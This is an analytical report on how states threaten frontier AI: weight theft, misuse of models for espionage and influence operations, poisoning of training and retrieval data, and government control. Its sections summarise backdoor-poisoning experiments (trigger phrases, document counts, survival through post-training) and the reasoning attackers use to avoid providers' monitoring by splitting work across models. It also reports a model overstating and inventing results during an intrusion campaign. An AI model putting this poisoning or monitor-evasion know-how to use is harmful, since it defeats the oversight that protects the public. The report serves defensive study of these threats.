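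Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, called ASL-3, and to pursue ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to reach SL4 on its own. When it introduced ASL-3 in 2025, it designed the weight security to stop attackers other than states, so its firm plans do not cover the attackers who matter most here.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy previously committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone would fall behind and leave less careful developers to set the pace. For weight theft, this argument is strongest when a competitor has a similar model with weaker security, because a thief can steal the same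 capability from the competitor. It is much weaker for the leading developer, since nobody else has an equivalent model to steal.

Anthropic did slow down later in the year without the commitment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company wanted time to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could get longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

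OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets thresholds for particular abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already linked stronger security for its research environments to early signs of these abilities and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

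If companies keep to these policies, the chance of a successful theft should fall when a model becomes more valuable to steal. But the thresholds are based on the harm a model could do, not its value to a thief, so a model could be very valuable to a commercial rival without reaching any of them.

### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and no company or government seems to have confirmed one in the year since. In September 2026, an advisory from American agencies and a report from Anthropic, released the same week, accused Chinese companies of distillation. Neither disclosed a weight theft, though both would have been obvious places to do so.

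By 2024, RAND knew of at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and possibly a second. Neither involved a break-in, so whether they count as theft depends on the definition. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days someone posted the weights online. The French company Mistral shared a model with early customers, and an employee of one customer leaked it.

| Case | What got out | Who took it | Was a state involved? |
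|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI chips and data-centre systems | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | Yes, as an intended beneficiary |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Technical details from staff discussions | An outside hacker | OpenAI believed not |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights | Unknown | No public sign |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Weights | A customer's employee | No public sign |
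| Mercor, 2026 | Data held by a company that supplies AI developers | Criminal hackers | No public sign |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model, but not its weights | A small group of unauthorised users | No public sign |

Of these cases, only Ding's has an established link to a state. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had taken plans for the machines that train and run models, not a model itself. According to the Justice Department, he copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. He also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign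 government or a body connected to it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the government asked for the theft, so the verdict doesn't establish that Beijing directed Ding.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their work, but that the hacker had not reached the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but told neither the public nor the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

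Both incidents from 2026 went through outside companies. Mercor, which hires experts to produce training material for leading AI developers, linked its breach to a compromised version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. The stolen data could reveal how those developers train their models, and Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor. In the other incident, Bloomberg reported that a few outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems. The outsiders could use the model but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards.

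### Why design secrets are harder to guard

Half of these cases involved know-how or data instead of a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) explains why know-how is harder to protect. It extends RAND's framework with input from 20 experts, mostly gathered at a 2025 workshop. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its best ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and many employees need them for their daily work. Limiting outgoing data does not stop ideas from leaking through conversation. Workshop participants noted that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

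Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods of attack, including six that apply only to stealing ideas, such as drawing an employee into conversation. The experts worried most about people, especially staff who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. They rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, because these depend on mistakes such as exposed passwords. Internal AI tools are a newer risk. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal a secret to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

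The main defence is to tell each employee only what they need to know. This becomes burdensome at the higher security levels. Researchers at the top level could work only at approved sites, would face travel restrictions and might have to live there. The experts largely agreed that strong protection requires such measures and that they are a heavy burden, but not on when the secrets are valuable enough to justify them.

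Stolen weights give a rival one working model immediately, while a better training method can improve every model the rival builds. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. Stolen methods containing a full year of that progress could let a rival spend $100 million on computing instead of $300 million. But the rival would need chips, data and skilled engineers to use them, and the advantage would shrink once others discovered the same methods. A strong competitor may therefore prefer the methods, while an intelligence service that wants a working tool would prefer the weights.

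### What a silent record can show

Spies try to leave no trace, and their victims often have reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that counting detected operations systematically underestimates how common and how feasible such attacks are.

How much the silence means depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance that a criminal group has stolen a frontier model's weights at 30%, and thinks there is an 80% chance that such a theft would have become public by now, because criminals tend to sell or publish what they take. If no case has surfaced, the analyst should lower the estimate to

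$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 8\%$$

For theft by a state, the analyst might also start at 30% but put the chance of exposure at only 10%. The same calculation then gives 28%. The absence of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence against theft by criminals but very weak evidence against theft by states.

The distillation campaigns are better evidence of whether Chinese companies have stolen weights. A company that already had Claude's current weights would have little reason to run thousands of fake accounts to collect the model's answers, so the companies that did this in the summer of 2026 probably didn't have them. An intelligence service could still have stolen the weights and withheld them from its own country's companies to keep the theft secret.

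## Hostile states as users of frontier models

A state that uses a frontier model through an account leaves every request on the provider's computers, where investigators can read it, whereas a state that steals the model's weights tries to leave no trace. The investigators' published reports are the most detailed public evidence of what states do with frontier models, although they cover only the accounts that a provider caught and chose to describe.

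### How providers identify a state's accounts

Payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses can show that several accounts belong together, but they rarely point to a government, because operators disguise them. Operators often reveal more in what they type. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes three Iranian propaganda operations whose operators hid their location to get around Anthropic's block on Iran, then repeatedly named their own institutions in conversations with Claude. Official branding on their documents and public information about the people involved confirmed the link.

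Anthropic also gets leads from outside the company. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to a domestic operation in Kenya.

Even when the activity is clear, the evidence linking it to a state can be weak. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that had targeted about fifty organisations and collected foreign military material of the kind a state would want. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. Anthropic calls this espionage but names no sponsor. It also warns that the skill shown in an operation no longer indicates who is behind it, because individuals using AI now run campaigns that once required a state's resources.

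### Espionage and surveillance

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it calls Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

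That percentage is the share of the work Claude did and doesn't measure success. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic published no evidence for attributing the operation to the Chinese state.

A Russian case from the September 2026 report had more concrete results. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied mail from at least eight organisations, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

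Anthropic argues that AI lowers an attacker's costs and leaves the possible gains largely unchanged, which makes previously marginal targets worth attacking. Suppose a target is worth 30 to a hacking group and an attempt has a 0.2 chance of success. The expected gain is 6, so an attempt is not worth making if it costs 8 but is if it costs 4. Better models can therefore increase hacking in general without making the models themselves more attractive to steal.

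The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes similar interests among Gemini users. Chinese and North Korean groups were especially interested in finding software flaws. One North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google gives no count of state-backed accounts or their victims, so its evidence can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

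Many of the states in Anthropic's report were watching their own citizens, at home or in exile. A consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. An Iranian organisation that used Claude claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. In China, a municipal police unit and a state security bureau used Claude to write daily reports on dissidents and politically sensitive incidents.

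Anthropic also describes six cases of weapons-related work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. One Chinese defence researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

None of Anthropic's cases involves an American agency. The US government is a customer of these companies, so its intelligence work with their models wouldn't appear as misuse.

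### Influence operations

Anthropic describes nine influence operations and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content that stays within a single community on a single platform) to six. The table compares three state-linked operations with a commercial one.

| Operation | Who ran it | What it produced | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian news in the Central African Republic | A Russian speaker tied to an organisation that Anthropic believes the SVR controls | Daily material for a local radio station, plus forged government documents | 4 |
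| Iranian propaganda | Users in three state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, false personas and posts in six languages | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghostwritten UN testimony | 3 |
| Fake local news sites | A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 |

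The operation with thousands of articles has the lowest rating in the table, and the one with a radio station has the highest. Claude made text easy to produce but couldn't supply an audience. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, and even there one matched Telegram post had only about 2,000 views. Google likewise says AI has not given influence operators breakthrough capabilities, and it had not found the content they made with Gemini in circulation.

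The ratings measure reach, not persuasion, and a provider cannot see what happens to the material once it leaves the platform. Anthropic's account of the Emirati case is inconsistent on this point. Its overview describes ghostwritten testimony delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, but the case study says Anthropic cannot confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

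OpenAI has exposed operations of the same kind. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, reports that the company banned a cluster of Russian ChatGPT accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that invented US-based and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Its operators also used ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, from which OpenAI learned how they were trying to avoid exposure. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind further Russian and Iranian operations.

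### Which model attackers choose

Some attackers want the best models. Google found Chinese groups trying to obtain premium accounts in bulk. One of them, which targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. The most determined attempt Anthropic describes came from Russian-speaking criminals, who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Their stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but they failed. Neither popularity nor ease of access can explain interest in an unreleased model, but this is one criminal group, and states may behave differently.

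There is also evidence that many attackers do without the strongest models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using cheap open-weight models or resold access to commercial ones. Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. This doesn't prove a lack of interest, because Mythos was not open to the public and Fable came out only in the last few months of the period.

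Strict safeguards on the best models explain part of the pattern, because they pushed some users towards other models, as with Zhipu's retreat from Fable. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who spent weeks planning work on highly pathogenic bird flu with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among its weakest models, because the safeguards on stronger ones would have blocked it. A platform that served virologists, some linked to military institutions, used other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

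#### Why a weaker model can be worth more

Monitoring has a cost for an attacker even when the model answers every question. The provider can close the accounts halfway through an operation, warn the victims and pass the evidence to governments. Suppose a monitored model is worth $S$ to the operation and a weaker one on the attacker's own computers is worth $W$. If the provider detects the operation with probability $d$, and detection wipes out the gain and causes a further loss $L$, the monitored model is the better choice only when

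$$(1-d)\,S - d\,L > W$$

A large enough capability lead can outweigh the risk of detection. Suppose an attacker can use a local model worth 70 or a monitored one worth 100, with a 20% chance of being detected on the monitored model. Detection would forfeit that model's value and add a loss of 60. The monitored model's expected value is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68, so the local model is the better choice. If a new release raises the monitored model's worth to 130, its expected value rises to 92 and it becomes the better choice.

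The original monitored model is also worth less in longer operations, because detection becomes more likely. If the chance of detection is 1% a day, a ten-day job has about a 10% chance of discovery, and the model is worth about 85. Over sixty days, the chance rises to 45% and the value falls to about 28. A state would therefore do better to use the monitored model for short jobs and a local one for a standing surveillance programme.

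The further loss should be especially large for an intelligence service, since its requests can reveal its targets to an American company. Yet Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators accepted that risk. Perhaps they underestimated the chance of detection, or found the alternatives much worse. They may also have thought losing some accounts mattered little, since new ones are easy to get. In one of the biology cases, the platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban.

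An attacker can also divide the work between models. Mali's surveillance system runs on local models, and its builder needed Claude only for design and engineering. Banning him stopped that work but did not affect the system already in use. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. Dividing the work lets an attacker use the best model briefly and keep the resulting software, which no provider can monitor.

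An attacker who uses a foreign service to avoid American monitoring may still be exposed to it, because the service may forward requests to an American model. DeepSeek secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, including some from an IT worker handling data for an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. Those requests exposed working login details for a Russian government database to Anthropic. Attackers can reliably keep their requests from a provider only by running a model on their own computers.

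For the same reason, providers' reports can't show how many attackers use local models. Evidence from victims helps only a little. Google found an attack tool that criminals had written to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that AI had helped write the tool and did not believe the model was Gemini, but it didn't identify the model.

### Whether the reports show a trend

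Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) provide the best time series in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They work at Anthropic and studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, giving each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so a change in how thoroughly Anthropic investigates could change the sample. The data also doesn't separate states from criminals.

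Up to 35 of the score's 100 points depend on how much the model can contribute to the requested harm and how the user accesses the model. The same requests to a better model could therefore score higher, so some of the rise may reflect Anthropic's new models rather than a change in who uses them or why. The types of activity are more informative. Users shifted from preparing tools towards finding accounts and extracting data inside networks they had already entered. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16.

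The other series are harder to read.

| Publisher | What the reports contain | Why they don't give a trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One commercial influence network in the first threat report, nine influence operations in September 2026 | Anthropic selects the most notable cases, not typical ones |
| OpenAI | Ten cases in June 2025, a single Russian campaign in August 2026 | The number of cases depends on the format of the report |
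| Google | Descriptions of how attackers use AI, updated every few months | The descriptions don't include a consistent count of accounts or groups |

The subjects of OpenAI's reports have also followed current events. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) came out a month before the US presidential election and stressed that year's elections around the world. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered topics from covert influence to job scams.

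Google's reports describe an escalation. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware. Three months later, Google again described productivity gains, this time in target research, deception and malware development. Google titled its September 2026 edition *From Prompting to Autonomy* and its November edition *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google's short version of the November findings, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), also promotes one of its security products. The escalation may well be real, but Google has a reason to emphasise it because it sells protection.

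The biology section of Anthropic's September report describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states. The search found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is a better basis for tracking trends than a collection of notable cases because it covers a fixed period and includes harmless use. Repeating the search every few months with the same definitions and detection methods would show whether those institutions were using Claude for more projects, and whether a new model changed what they used it for.

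## Planting text to change what models say

An outsider doesn't need an account or the weights to steer a model. Models learn from the public web, and many search it before answering, so anyone who publishes text there has some chance of changing their answers. Doing this on purpose is called data poisoning. A government can also change models' answers unintentionally by filling the web with its own news.

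### Training and retrieval

A planted page that gets into a model's pre-training data can leave a trace in the weights that lasts as long as the model is in use. Only someone who holds the weights can remove it, and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, warn that removal may mean retraining from scratch. Taking the page down doesn't help much, because developers reuse old crawls. FineWeb, a public collection of more than 15 trillion tokens of English, contains pages from crawls between 2013 and 2025.

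Text can also reach a model through retrieval, when a chatbot searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the search keeps returning the page. Many more people can correct the effect. The site's owner can delete the page, the search engine can demote it, the developer can block the site, and a newspaper can publish a better article on the subject.

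Planted documents can strongly affect a model's answers while the model is retrieving them. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which planting five documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. On the open web, though, an attacker also has to get the documents into the search results.

### The 250-document experiment

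The best-known experiment on training data comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after the trigger, which would make the model produce gibberish.

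The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

If the number of documents stays constant, their share shrinks as training sets grow. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the standard training sets had about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with $N$ parameters, the poisoned share is therefore

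$$s = \frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20N} = \frac{21{,}000}{N}$$

| Training set | Size in tokens | Share taken by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2-billion-parameter model | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| All of English FineWeb (not tested) | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% |

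In the last row, one token in 36 million is poisoned. Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to plant the same few documents. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. But nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a frontier model. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion parameters, over 200 times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

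The result is also weak evidence about political opinions. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training. No clean document teaches the model to respond differently to a made-up trigger, but thousands of other articles about Crimea could counteract a planted one. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive post-training.

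### Later experiments

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A trigger planted in the pre-training data survived ordinary post-training and worked more reliably in the larger models.

Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often models trained on it preferred that company. When the planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, that rate rose by 3 percentage points in a 65-million-parameter model and by 11 in a 1.3-billion-parameter one.

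The larger model was also trained on more poisoned text, because its training set was larger. It is fairer to compare models trained on roughly the same amount of poisoned text. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a rate of 0.01%, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. A 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 at a rate of 0.001%, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The effect was similar although the poisoned share was ten times smaller, which suggests that the absolute amount may matter for simple preferences too.

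Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to respond to requests. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Instruction tuning may overwrite a general preference by giving the model practice at ordinary answers, but leave a backdoor intact because its trigger never comes up, which would make planted opinions more fragile than planted backdoors.

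Graf and colleagues also estimated how likely a comment planted on a website is to reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of those pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the remainder passed the filters for language and quality. The chance for a randomly chosen page is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

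At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which automated software could do. The estimate is based on one public set of filters, and frontier developers may use stricter ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish-style attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims, so ordinary-looking propaganda may survive a rewrite that would remove the 250 documents.

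### State media in the training data

A government that runs its own newspapers can get its text into training data without hiding it in comment sections. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected, then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites would miss most of them.

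Waight and colleagues then further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on other state news or ordinary Chinese web text also made its answers more pro-government, but by less. Llama 2 had originally been trained on little Chinese text, which probably made its answers easier to change than those of a model trained on the same articles among trillions of other tokens.

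Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues asked the models the same questions in two languages. For questions about China, human judges rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For other questions, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance. In a comparison of 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and people who write in the local language may sincerely hold different views from people who write in English. The additional training of Llama 2 makes state media a plausible cause, but doesn't show how much of the difference state media explains.

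Waight and colleagues think this influence has been mostly unintentional, because governments wrote the articles for human readers. If so, the amount of state media in a training set is not evidence that a state is paying attention to AI models, though it could encourage a state to start.

The largest survey of such material covers 118 million articles from 136 countries. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. These outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, because state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The latest jump in their share of state-media pages came mostly from independent public broadcasters blocking the crawlers.

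Smaller languages are much more exposed. State media account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets publish more than half of those state media pages in both languages.

Li, Haider and colleagues also tested retrieval using 720 questions about disputed territories. Giving a model articles from one country's state media shifted its answers towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write for foreigners, had the strongest effect. When the model could draw on the state media of every country involved, its answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy. They tested four older models, including GPT-4o, so newer models may behave differently.

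### The Pravda network

The most prominent suspected case of deliberate planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites traced to Moscow by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own material, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but the German broadcaster DW reports that some of its pages get only around 1,000 visitors a month.

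So much output for so few readers suggests that the intended audience is machines. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But a failing network that published in bulk to impress its funders might look the same from outside.

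The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, found a much lower rate. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, running each one from two countries and repeating it to allow for random variation. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited Pravda sites, but only 1% cited those sites in support of a false claim.

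NewsGuard's prompts may explain part of the gap. The study's researchers describe them as obscure and designed to get round safeguards. Such prompts show what a determined user can extract, which may differ greatly from what an ordinary user sees. The researchers also accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation, but the published breakdown seems to contradict this because it lists debunked claims separately.

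All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered, not from questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers call such gaps in coverage "data voids", where a chatbot uses a bad source because its search finds nothing better. But obscurity can't explain the whole difference between their results and NewsGuard's, because ten of their 13 questions were narrow, and five came from NewsGuard. Their test also covered fewer chatbots and took place about seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so some companies may already have fixed the problem.

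Data voids and deliberate manipulation can work together, although the researchers present them as alternatives. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps that others have left. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe websites until AI systems pick it up and reinforce it. The Pravda network may also have reached training data through Wikipedia. Developers commonly train on Wikipedia, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited the network's sites.

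### Do planters choose their targets?

A web page is available to every model that crawls or searches the web, so a planter pays once to reach all of them. If model $m$ has $U_m$ users who ask about the subject, and the planted text changes a fraction $\Delta_m$ of their answers, the expected payoff is

$$v\sum_m U_m\,\Delta_m - C$$

where $v$ is the value of one changed answer and $C$ is the cost of publishing. Unlike the payoff from stealing a model, this doesn't depend on the gap between the target and the attacker's own best model. Capability matters only if it brings in more users or changes how easily the text sways the answers.

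None of the audits shows anyone planting text for one particular model. The Pravda network publishes so much that it seems to be trying to reach all of them. A more selective planter would probably look for an easy target. Graf and colleagues point to models for less common languages, where a small amount of text has a large effect, and models whose developers publish their data filters, which lets an attacker test text against them in advance. Few models of either kind are at the frontier.

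### Do stronger models resist better?

Newer models are better at recognising known propaganda. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on 14 Russian narratives, using neutral, biased and manipulative questions in three languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 88.9, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026). The best model from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 73.1, which would put it in the bottom third of the 2026 models.

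How well a model resists propaganda depends on its developer as well as its release date. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models did best, followed by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, while even the newest model from the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which may have favoured other Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its grading.

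NewsGuard's more recent results are also encouraging. In August 2026, it and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The questions differed from those in NewsGuard's 2025 test, so the two results don't measure a trend. Chatbots were also still citing material from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, Euronews reported in July (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026).

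Experiments on model size are less reassuring. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that larger models' predictions on clean text are more sensitive to random corruption of the training text. Among the commercial models that Waight and colleagues tested, the larger ones were also more likely to favour the Chinese government when asked in Chinese than when asked in another language. The Chinese-language answer was the more favourable one 69% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus.

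| Study | Effect measured | Models | What happens as size increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | The same number of documents is enough |
| Hu and colleagues | A trigger that survives post-training | 0.6 to 4 billion | The effect gets stronger |
| Graf and colleagues | A company preference after instruction tuning | 65 million to 1.3 billion | The effect mostly gets weaker |
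| Waight and colleagues | More pro-government answers in Chinese than in English | Commercial Claude and GPT models | The difference gets larger |

These results are compatible with the better scores on propaganda tests. Those tests mostly use claims that fact-checkers have already examined, and a more capable model knows more to check them against. But a slant absorbed from thousands of articles may not contain any false claim to catch. When Waight and colleagues repeated their audits on 2026 models for the study's companion website, every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

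Developers can try to remove the slant before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian-language text by topic. They reasoned that the state's view is overrepresented online because Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights. Filtering by topic can catch propaganda copied onto ordinary websites, which a list of banned sites would miss. But it can also remove independent writing on the same subjects, and the developer has to decide which political views count as propaganda.

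## Governments dictating how models behave

A government with legal authority over a developer can tell the developer how its model should behave and punish a refusal, so it doesn't have to plant text and hope that a model picks it up.

Some of these demands cover what a model may say about a leader, a border or a social question, and others cover which jobs a customer may give it. A developer can change a model's opinions by choosing its training data or by rewarding approved answers in post-training. It can also put filters around the model or add system instructions, which the model reads before each conversation. Limits on use may exist only in the usage terms that a customer accepts by contract. Trained behaviour stays with the weights when someone downloads them, but filters and system instructions usually stay on the developer's computers.

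| Lever | Typical demand | How the state can check |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Registration before public launch | Officials review the application |
| Content tests | A minimum score on set questions | The developer or an outside tester samples the answers |
| Purchasing terms | A neutral model, or freedom to use it for any lawful purpose | Officials read the developer's documents and can cancel the contract |
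| Investigation and litigation | Internal records or changes to the product | Courts and prosecutors can compel disclosure |
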